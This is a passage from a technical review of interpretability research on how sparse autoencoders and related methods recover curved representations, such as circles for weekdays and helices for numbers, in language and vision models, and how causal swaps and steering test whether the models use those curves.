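where $\nu$ is the viscosity. Apart from numerical error, the enstrophy can only fall. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so ranking the time steps by enstrophy is the same as ranking them from last to first. Any feature whose activity tends to fall during the simulation will pass the threshold, whatever it responds to. Shuffling does not protect against this, for the same reason that it is a poor control for arches.

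The method would also miss most features on a curve. If features tiled the range of enstrophy, as the character-count features tile a line of text, only those near the ends would rise or fall steadily with enstrophy. A feature that peaked in the middle would have a correlation with enstrophy near zero and drop out of the ranking.

The maps of where features are active are inconclusive. At an early time step, several features were active in the same parts of the flow in two different simulations, but the maps became less alike later. Walrus received the true state of the simulation at every step, so accumulated forecasting errors can't explain the change. A network's activity can also easily appear to follow swirling motion. In an earlier SAE study of a smaller fluid model, *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu and Liu (2025) found that 70% of the points their features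 selected lay in regions of high vorticity, compared with 10% of random points. But selecting points by the length of the activation vector, without any features, gave 64%.

Comparing simulations at the same time step could separate enstrophy from elapsed time in Walrus. Flows with different viscosities lose enstrophy at different rates, so their enstrophy would differ at step 80, for example. Plotting each feature's activity against enstrophy at that step would show whether features rise steadily with enstrophy, peak at different values of it, or don't vary with it. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald repeated their ranking across all their simulations, and the best feature reached 0.88, but enstrophy falls over time in every one of those simulations.

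## What sparse autoencoders do to a curve, and how to recover it

Whether a feature in Walrus rises steadily with enstrophy or peaks at one value of it depends on the SAE as well as on Walrus, because an SAE can divide the same curve into features in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues worked out a theory of these divisions. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

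Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds that matter for the current input. A sentence about a cold Tuesday, for example, might contribute one point on a temperature curve and one on a weekday ring. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use this model to define what it would mean for an SAE to find a manifold. They don't claim that real networks fit the model exactly.

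### Three ways to divide a circle

Suppose one of the manifolds is a circle of radius 1. In the tidiest outcome, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild the whole circle. At angle $t$, their strengths are cos $t$ and sin $t$, so both are active almost everywhere, and together they specify $t$. More generally, an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of features, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, rebuilds every point on it to within a small error.

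In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold. Ten features might each cover 36° of the circle, and as the angle increases, one switches off and the next switches on. In dilution, the stretches overlap so much that several features redundantly cover every point. The circle might then have thirty features, with four active at any angle. (The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of which are active at most counts, are closer to shattering.)

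As Engels and colleagues expected, sparsity favors shattering over capture, because capture needs two active features at almost every point and shattering needs only one. Shattering is less accurate, since a feature's direction is exactly right only in the middle of its stretch. With ten features, the average squared error is 3.2% of the squared radius, and with twenty it is 0.8%. An SAE with enough features can therefore halve the number of active features with little loss of accuracy. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for any manifold that takes up several dimensions.

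### When a few features are enough

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by $k$ of the dictionary's directions, and the SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$. Suppose also that no two directions in the dictionary are too similar, meaning that their dot product is below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. This limit is one third for a circle ($k=2$) and one fifth for a helix ($k=3$). Then an idealised method of choosing features captures the manifold with an error at most proportional to $\lambda$.

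The idealised method, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts the part that the directions chosen so far can reconstruct, and repeats the search on the remainder. An SAE's encoder chooses all its features in a single pass, so the theorem does not cover it.

The limit on similarity also prevents a dictionary from having a third direction in a circle's plane. Of any three lines through the origin in a plane, two meet at 60° or less, which gives a dot product of at least 0.5. For larger $k$, the limit likewise rules out an extra direction, because $k+1$ directions in $k$ dimensions always include a pair with a dot product of at least $1/k$. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude the surplus features that make shattering and dilution possible.

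In a standard SAE, the ReLU also rules out negative strengths, so features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild only the quarter of the circle where both coordinates are positive. Three directions 120° apart could rebuild the whole circle, but their dot products are −0.5, which violates the condition. The theorem avoids this problem only because matching pursuit allows negative strengths.

### Forty-eight known shapes

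To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations with known manifolds. They used 48 shapes (six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They then trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations. Each SAE kept a fixed number of features active per input, and that number ranged from 3 to 25 across SAEs.

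For each shape, they picked the few dictionary directions that best explained its contribution and measured how much of that contribution those directions alone could rebuild. With about as many directions as the shape has dimensions, this score peaked when the SAE kept around four features active. When the SAE kept more features active, more of them responded to each shape and each was less specific, as in dilution.

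A peak at four active features is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. The shapes have 2.6 embedding dimensions on average, so four of them together take up about 10.5 dimensions, but four active features can span only four. Full capture should need ten or eleven active features. The method that Bhalla and colleagues used to group features, described below, gave its clearest results with 8 to 16, which fits this estimate better. Also, only one setting below four was tested, so there is little evidence that capture gets worse below the peak.

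The test is easier than a real network in one respect. The embedding dimensions of the 48 shapes add up to 126, just under the 128 available, which is too few to force superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' criterion. The shapes still overlap because they are placed randomly.

### Temperatures and years in Llama

The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features each. The types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The researchers traced the manifolds with prompts such as "Today it's 75 degrees Fahrenheit outside", varying the temperature, and with similar prompts for ages, colours, weekdays and years.

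None of this produced compact capture. Averaged over manifolds and SAEs, the share of variance explained kept growing as the researchers added features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, gives an example from the temperature curve. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end, and one for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither suggests a temperature scale.

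The conclusion depends on knowing the embedding dimension, which is harder to establish in Llama than for an artificial helix. As the random walk showed, a path can look simpler than it is when plotted on a few principal components. If the years take up ten dimensions but seem to take up only three in a plot, ten SAE features for them are not redundant.

The features for years show another complication. Some encode the decade, but in most of the SAEs others respond to the last digit, so they are active every ten years. A helix that completes one turn per decade would produce this pattern. If a network stores the year $t$ at

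$$(t,\ \cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10))$$

a feature that reads the second coordinate above a threshold is active around 1980, 1990 and 2000. Such a feature covers many separate stretches of the curve, so it is not a tile in the usual sense.

Tokenization is a simpler explanation. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the model receives 1987 as "198" and "7". The researchers recorded the activation at the last token, which for these prompts is the final digit. A feature for the token "7" would then be active every ten years even if the model had no helix. Writing the years in words, or recording the activation a few tokens later, would help distinguish the two explanations.

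Bhalla and colleagues also compared different SAEs. The SAEs' dictionary directions matched poorly, but their features gave very similar coordinates for points from a single manifold. This fits Miao and colleagues' suspicion that SAEs disagree on directions because they can divide the same variable in many ways. Some agreement on coordinates is expected, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations accurately has to preserve the distances between them.

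### Grouping features by when they are active

If an SAE has diluted a curve, one could try to recover it by finding all the features that belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that features of the same curve need not have similar directions and are not especially likely to. The two features that capture a circle are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. When ten features shatter the circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.81, but features on opposite sides have a similarity of −1.

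They propose to use the pattern of activity instead. Features that capture a manifold are active together, and features that shatter it exclude each other, so in both cases their activity is related. Simple correlations are misleading, however, because two features can be correlated only through a third. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, separates direct from indirect relations. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity the probability

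$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relation between features $i$ and $j$. The coupling is zero exactly when the two features are independent given the activity of all the others. For example, if three features are each active half the time, with $J_{12} = J_{23} = 1$ and $J_{13} = 0$, the correlation between the first and second is 0.76. The first and third have a correlation of 0.58, although their coupling is zero, because each tends to be active with the second.

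The signs of the couplings within a group indicate how the SAE has divided the manifold. They are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. The researchers found the groups by applying a standard network community detection method to the absolute values of the couplings, so that exclusion counts as much as joint activity. They then used PCA to check that each group's activity had only a few main dimensions.

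On one of the Llama SAEs, this procedure found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without any labels. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which orders scientific passages by how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is. These examples show that the procedure can find manifolds, but they don't show what share of them it finds.

The direct comparison between the Ising couplings and similarity of directions is small. It used the three best features for each of three manifolds, which gives 9 pairs of features from the same manifold and 27 from different ones. The couplings clearly separated the two kinds of pair, while similarity of directions did not. But the probability that one feature is active when another is active worked just as well, so the test doesn't show that the Ising model is needed. Similarity of directions can still be useful. Neighbouring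 tiles on a circle have similar directions, so a method that follows chains of neighbours can collect all ten, and Engels and colleagues did find the weekdays, months and years. Their rule should work worst for captured manifolds and for tiles with wide gaps between them.

Rare features are a problem for the Ising model too. If two independent features are each active on one token in 1,000, both will be active on about one token in a million, so it takes many millions of tokens to distinguish features that exclude each other from features that are unrelated. The groups are also least distinct under dilution, which is what Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. They call the procedure a workaround until there are methods that look for manifolds directly.

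### Learning directions in blocks

Fel and colleagues propose such a method, the block-sparse featurizer (BSF). It divides the dictionary into blocks of, say, three directions each, and limits the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. The encoder turns an activation into one short vector $z_g$ for each block $g$, keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up what remains:

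$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\ \text{active}} z_g D_g$$

where the rows of $D_g$ are the directions in the block. There is no ReLU, so coordinates can be negative. For a circle, a block with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) represents the point at 120° as (−0.5, 0.87). The length of this vector, 1, indicates that the feature is present, and its direction gives the angle. All the points on the circle use the same block, so shattering it no longer saves anything.

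That is the simplest version. A "Grassmannian" version keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode. A third version shortens each block's vector by a learned amount and switches off blocks whose vectors shrink to zero.

On artificial sums of known shapes, one block of a BSF reconstructed between 93% and 97% of the variance of the shape it matched, close to the achievable 99%. An ordinary SAE reconstructed about 53%. An accompanying post, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun), reports that BSFs did better even when the SAE could combine as many of its best directions as a block contains. The data came from the model that BSFs assume, so a good score was expected, but the test shows that training can find the right blocks.

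The same test shows that multi-dimensional units are not enough unless their contributions are added. A rival method, MFA, assigns each activation to several low-dimensional regions, with weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average. If one manifold contributes (1, 0, 0) and another (0, 0, 2), the activation is (1, 0, 2). Every weighted average of the two contributions lies on the segment between them, which does not contain that point. MFA explained only 38% of the variance, but 88% when Fel and colleagues added the parts instead of averaging them.

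The correct answer isn't known for real activations, so the researchers compared methods by how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because identifying the active blocks takes less information than identifying each active direction separately. For a dictionary of 24,576 separate directions with 48 active at a time, identifying the active ones takes 497 bits. If the same directions are grouped into 8,192 blocks of three, with 16 blocks active, it takes 164. In DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues caution that description length changes little near this minimum, so the advantage of blocks over single directions is more reliable than the exact best block size.

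Blocks can shorten descriptions without containing curves, because a block describes a flat subspace, and two ordinary features that often occur together would save bits by sharing one. Engels and colleagues' indices could help identify such cases, since a block with two independent features would have a low separability index. The advantage of blocks also shrank in wider dictionaries, where several small blocks can cover one manifold, so a BSF can fragment a curve too.

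### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The orientation of a curve in an image is a good test, because researchers studied it in InceptionV1, an image classifier, long before SAEs became popular. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described the roughly ten orientation neurons mentioned earlier, which leave gaps between their preferred orientations. In 2024, Gorton trained SAEs on the network and found features for orientations that had no neuron. These features filled most of the gaps but divided orientation into still more pieces.

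Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with blocks of 16 dimensions and showed the network synthetic curves rotated through 360°. One block was active at every orientation, and its contribution traced a closed loop. To describe the loop, they split it into harmonics:

$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta + b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

where $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are vectors. (The formula leaves out the loop's centre.) The first harmonic goes around once as the curve makes a full turn. The second goes around twice, so it is the same for two curves that differ by 180°, and the third repeats every 120°. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Fel and colleagues suggest that the second explains some neurons, described in 2020, that respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°.

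Harmonics can describe any loop, including a noisy one, so the researchers tested whether noise could have produced the higher harmonics. They split the block's input into its first harmonic and a remainder, replaced the remainder with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each held 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% in the real data. Their shares were larger in the network's raw response, at 25.9% and 16.8%, so the BSF did not create these harmonics.

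This rules out only noise that is independent from one angle to the next. With 1,800 angles, the energy of such noise spreads over about 900 harmonics, so almost any smooth loop would have more energy in the second and third. Tuning curves alone can produce higher harmonics. In the earlier example of four head-direction neurons, the joint activity has 84% of its variance in the first harmonic and 15% in the second, although the example has no built-in similarity between opposite headings. Narrower tuning curves spread the variance over more harmonics. A more informative control would therefore use made-up neurons with tuning curves as wide as the real ones.

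The result for orientation itself is stronger. A single unit, learned without labels, covers the whole range that neurons and SAE features divide up. This clearly improves the description, but it doesn't show that the network treats orientation as a single variable, because the neurons' joint activity would trace a loop even without a BSF.

The harmonics also affect another of Fel and colleagues' findings, that DINOv3 blocks with 16 available dimensions used only about three on average. They measured this by stable rank, the sum of the squared variances along a block's principal components divided by the square of the largest variance. If each harmonic in the orientation block splits its variance evenly between two dimensions, the first four harmonics take up eight dimensions, yet the stable rank is only about 2.3. A rippled curve can therefore occupy more dimensions than its stable rank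 suggests.

A block can also have more dimensions than a variable needs. Fel and colleagues gave DINOv3 images of twelve 3D objects rendered under a moving simulated sun. They found one block that tracked the amount of light on the object and another that tracked its shadow, and both responded to all twelve objects. But the first block encoded the amount of light in the length of its vector, and an ordinary SAE feature could also represent that amount by its strength.

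The researchers doubt that blocks suit language or video as well as they suit images. One likely difficulty is that the block size is fixed. A three-dimensional block cannot hold Haiku's representation of the character count, which takes six dimensions, but larger blocks leave more room for unrelated features.

### More features or curved ones

Training a larger SAE does not solve the problem, because the new features may only divide a curve more finely. Suppose a circle of radius 1 is present in one input in ten, and an SAE already covers it with 20 features. Another 20 would cut the average squared error on those inputs from 0.8% to 0.2% of the squared radius. Averaged over all inputs, each added feature reduces the squared error by about 0.00003. A feature for a new concept of the same strength reduces it by 1, the full squared length, each time the concept occurs, so it helps more only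 if the concept occurs more than about once in 33,000 inputs.

An SAE could therefore keep subdividing common curves while missing rare concepts, and the number of features would be a poor guide to the number of concepts. The problem is worse for surfaces, where halving the width of the tiles takes four times as many tiles. A 2025 paper by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath examines how SAEs scale in the presence of manifolds. The severity in practice depends on how common curves are and how much noise surrounds them, because finer tiles stop helping once the remaining error is mostly noise.

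Another option is to make the features nonlinear. In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis proposed bilinear autoencoders for finding manifolds. A bilinear feature multiplies two linear readings of the activation, so it can respond to a quadratic expression such as $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. This expression equals 1 on a circle of radius 1, so a single feature can detect the whole circle. The Grassmannian BSF uses the same expression, because the squared length of a block's vector is a sum of squared linear readings.

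Recognising the circle does not give the position on it, and other quadratic expressions give the position only partly. On the circle, $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ equals $\cos 2t$ and $2x_1x_2$ equals $\sin 2t$, and both have the same value at $t$ as at the opposite angle, $t + \pi$. Quadratic expressions also make superposed concepts harder to separate. If another concept adds $u$ to the first coordinate, $x_1^2$ becomes $x_1^2 + 2x_1u + u^2$, and the middle term depends on both concepts. A linear reading has no such term, because its value for a sum of concepts is the sum of its values for each one.

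### Fragments across an image

SAEs also divide continuous things for a reason other than curvature. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that an SAE's loss treats every patch of an image separately, so shuffling the patches' activations would not change the loss. Training therefore does not favour a feature that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it, although neighbouring patches in real images are usually alike.

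Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, estimates part of each patch's features from the surrounding patches and uses a second set of features for the rest. An added penalty pushes the first part to be similar between neighbouring patches and the second to be different. On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. With TopK SAEs on activations from DINOv2, an earlier model in the same series as DINOv3, the score for how well the best feature detected each kind of object or surface rose from 57.5 to 65.4. But Spatial-SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, mostly in fine detail that changes from patch to patch.

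These tests used concepts such as grass, ceilings and staircases, so they provide little evidence about curves of one variable. But the two kinds of fragmentation may be related. If light fades gradually across a wall, neighbouring patches lie at neighbouring points on a brightness curve, and an SAE that has split the curve among many features will use different features for them. A penalty on such changes should favour features that cover more of the curve. Conversely, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of four dimensions gave maps about five times smoother than single directions in one setting, without any spatial penalty. Training a Spatial-SAE on their rendered objects, with the sun moving in small steps, would show whether agreement between patches also reduces the number of features that cover the range of brightness.

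## Whether the network uses the curve

A network can contain a curve that no later layer uses, as GPT-2 small does. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. They traced the answer to the model's last few MLPs, which raise the probability of end years later than the start year. On prompts like this, the model's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U, which looks as if it encodes size. But Engels and colleagues report that Hanna and colleagues found this shape has no causal role. PCA tends to produce an arch from any smooth data, so the U can appear even if the network doesn't use it.

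### Four kinds of test

Researchers can test whether a network uses a curve in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Remove the subspace that contains the curve. This can show that the subspace matters, but not how the values are arranged in it.
2. Swap one value for another, for example by replacing the centroid for Monday with the centroid for Thursday. If the answer changes to match, each position stands for its value. Seven unrelated points would pass this test as well.
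3. Move along the curve in small steps and check that the output passes through the intermediate values in order, including values that played no part in fitting the curve.
4. Trace the mechanism, by finding the attention heads and neurons that write and read the curve and showing that what they do depends on its shape.

The account of character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku is convincing because it combines ablation and swaps with a traced mechanism. The evidence for most other curves is less complete.

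### Swapping days and months

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, even though it also represents days and months as circles.

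To edit the day, the researchers first fitted a linear probe that maps the first five principal components of the activation at the day's token to a circle, with day number $\alpha$ at $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's exact point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. The edited activation therefore contained no information about the day except its position on the circle.

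In early layers, this edit worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Thursday. It usually worked better than copying the five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer ended up 2.58 logits ahead of the old one on average, which makes it about 13 times as likely. (Logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities.)

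The researchers also used the weekday plane they had found by grouping SAE features, a method that involved no calendar questions. This plane gave a lead of 2.01 logits. Two layers earlier, it gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had no effect. The circle is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of fitting a probe to 49 prompts.

They then tried points inside and outside the circle, at 100 angles and at distances of up to twice the radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is weak evidence that the model treats the angle as continuous. If a later layer scored each day by a dot product, doubling the distance from the centre would double every score, and the same day would still score highest even if the model represented only seven points.

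All of these experiments are swaps, so they show that the models read the day from its position on the circle, but not that the models add two days by moving two places around it.

### Six months after August is month 14

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a movement in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses a different method. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February.

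The researchers first searched for subspaces that each carry one quantity, such as the starting month or the number of months to add. The search adjusts a subspace until swapping its contents between two prompts changes the answer as expected. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. At the last token, swapping either quantity worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums showed the same pattern, so layer 18 probably does the adding for all of them.

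Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the starting month at the month's own token in every layer. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed one.

Swaps between tasks are much stronger evidence. When the researchers moved the answer's subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". These swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for each calendar or clock task, and for months they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly. In the other direction, moving the subspace from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these reverse swaps gave the expected sum, with or without the extra hundred, and none produced a month.

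If Llama added months by rotating around a circle of twelve, totals of 3 and 15 would land on the same point, because both mean March. In the swaps, the two totals produced different numbers. The swaps also show that some of the model's mistakes come from failing to convert the total into a month. In 63% of the month questions it answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, it had still computed the correct total (here 30).

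Engels and colleagues edited the day or month at its own token, in early layers. If Llama 3 8B works like Llama 3.1, changing January to April there would only change the number that enters the sum from 1 to 4. The circle is still how the model stores which month it has read, but the edits are compatible with base-10 addition, so we can no longer take them as evidence that a model does modular arithmetic on that circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently. They also did not examine how Llama turns 14 into February, and a circle of months could still be involved in that step.

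### The number helix and the clock

The ordinary numbers that Llama adds also lie on a kind of curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h(a) = C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)^{\!\top}$$

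with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, fitted by regression, places these nine coordinates in the network's activation space. With one period the shape would be an ordinary helix, so they call this one a generalised helix. The first coordinate gives the size of the number, the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and the part with period 2 shows whether it is even.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out when the researchers applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360. They also chose a period of 100, partly because it was prominent and partly because it suits a base-10 number system.

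The helix is less smooth than the curve for the character count. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, and the cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so this part of the helix is a yes-or-no feature.

To test the fit, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activation with the one the helix predicts for the original number. At the best layer for each method, the helix raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the real activation, 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

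The polynomial's poor result is informative because a polynomial can describe a smooth scale from small to large but not a repeating last digit. The helix still leaves something out, since the nine principal components did better than it on three tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving a simple equation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding their angles, the "clock" method known from small networks, but on several circles. For 38 and 27, the angles on the circle with period 10 add up to 180°, the position of 5, which is the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, they add up to 234°, the position of 65. The circle with period 100 gives the approximate answer, and the circle with period 10 distinguishes it from nearby numbers. They suspect that adding along the straight coordinate would be less accurate because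 GPT-J's version of that coordinate is noisy.

When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy each number's helix to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum described the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did, judged by the effect on the answer.

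How the MLPs add the angles is still unexplained. One way would be to use the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

and the matching one for the sine. The network would then have to multiply something that depends on the first number by something that depends on the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it does, but they could not find this calculation in GPT-J. They also found that the helix for the sum had a weaker causal role in Llama than in the other two models.

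Feucht and colleagues found part of the missing mechanism in Llama, 28 neurons that write mainly to the subspace for the sum. These are about 0.2% of the neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. With one exception, the neurons they identified for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

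The neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. Each neuron adds a vector in the plane of its group's circle, and together the vectors point to the angle of the correct answer. For four hours after 18:00, for example, they point to the position of 22 on each circle. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with period 2, some probability moved to neighbouring answers, which are odd when the correct answer is even.

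Each neuron in this type of MLP multiplies two linear functions of the activation, as the identity requires, although one of them first passes through a smooth threshold function. On the calendar and clock questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one function depended mainly on the starting value and the other mainly on the amount to add. On ordinary sums, each function depended on both numbers in every neuron, so it remains a conjecture that the network uses the identity.

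Later layers may also use more than the circles. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for the circles on ordinary sums, then used the probes to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only when they made the circles ten times their normal size.

### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along curves in small steps. They used calendar questions again, and also questions about letters ("What is four letters after m?") and ages. Most of their experiments were on layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B.

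To build a path, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged the activations that shared a correct answer. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces, through the averages. To steer from Monday to Friday, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the spline in turn. For comparison, they did the same along the straight line between the Monday and Friday averages.

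Probability moved from Monday to Friday one day at a time along the spline, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single valid answer.

To score a path, the researchers drew a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs were from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is zero when they are identical. Lower scores are better:

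| Task | Along the spline | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

In all four tasks, the straight line scores between 2.6 and 3 times as high as the spline. These ratios are easier to interpret than the scores themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues define the score as an average along the path, but an average of 5.21 would mean almost no overlap with the model's ordinary outputs, so the reported scores may be sums over the steps.

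Some of this advantage is built in, because the spline passes through the average activation for Tuesday, where we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday", while the straight line from Monday to Friday passes far from it. A stricter comparison would use a path of straight segments from each day to the next. When the variable is age, a better test would be to fit the spline to even ages and check whether the model gives odd ages at the points in between.

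The experiment is also limited by the choice of layer. Llama has already done the addition by layer 28, so steering there changes the answer rather than the quantities used to compute it. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments control outputs directly and leave intermediate variables for later work. Their results therefore don't conflict with the other study's account of base-10 addition, even though both studies used the same model and similar questions.

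### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from outputs to activations, with a procedure they call pullback. They chose a path along the curve of ordinary outputs, for example from Thursday to Sunday. For each point on the path, they searched for an activation that would make the model produce the probabilities at that point. The search adjusted the activation's first 32 principal components and did not use the spline as a target.

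The activations the search found were still fairly close to the spline, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. For straight lines, the R² was between 0.23 and 0.42. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that the two curves did not have to match, since a path through activation space could have produced messy, unrelated outputs. The weekday search could also have found different activations, because it had 32 numbers to adjust and only seven independent probabilities to match. But it searched only the directions in which ordinary activations vary most, which probably brought its results closer to the spline.

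Distances along the two curves also agreed, with a correlation of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks. The agreement is less impressive for letters and ages, whose curves are open. Distance along any open curve with roughly even spacing grows with the number of steps between values, so the correlation between two such curves will be close to 1.

The method also worked on a five-by-five grid of words that Llama had learned from the prompt. Steering along one axis had little effect on the other.

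In a test on images, the researchers trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car tries to drive out of a valley. Steering along the spline moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its final position. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, but the two curves were almost certain to agree because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the distance between an activation and the average activation for each position. The images are better evidence because the network's own decoder produced them.

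### A curve for an inferred mean

Sarfati and colleagues found a curve in Llama-3.2-1B that represents the mean of a series of normally distributed numbers. This curve is a useful test because predictions about such a series can change almost continuously, whereas a weekday question has only seven possible answers. The researchers steered last-layer activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, aiming to make the model predict numbers with a mean of 500 and an unchanged standard deviation of 100.

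The mean prediction rose along both a straight line and a spline through the average activations. The predictions also became much more spread out along the line, but their spread stayed much closer to 100 along the spline. A smooth path based on probe vectors instead of activations kept the spread steady only between means of about 300 and 500.

It is not obvious why the straight line fails. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and applies one linear map to get the logits. Halfway along a straight line, the logits should therefore be roughly the average of those at the two ends. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 100, the logit of a number $x$ is $-(x-\mu)^2/(2\cdot100^2)$, plus a constant. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives

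$$-\frac{(x-300)^2 + (x-700)^2}{4\cdot 100^2} = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} - 2$$

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. If the model's predictions followed a normal distribution exactly, the straight line would work.

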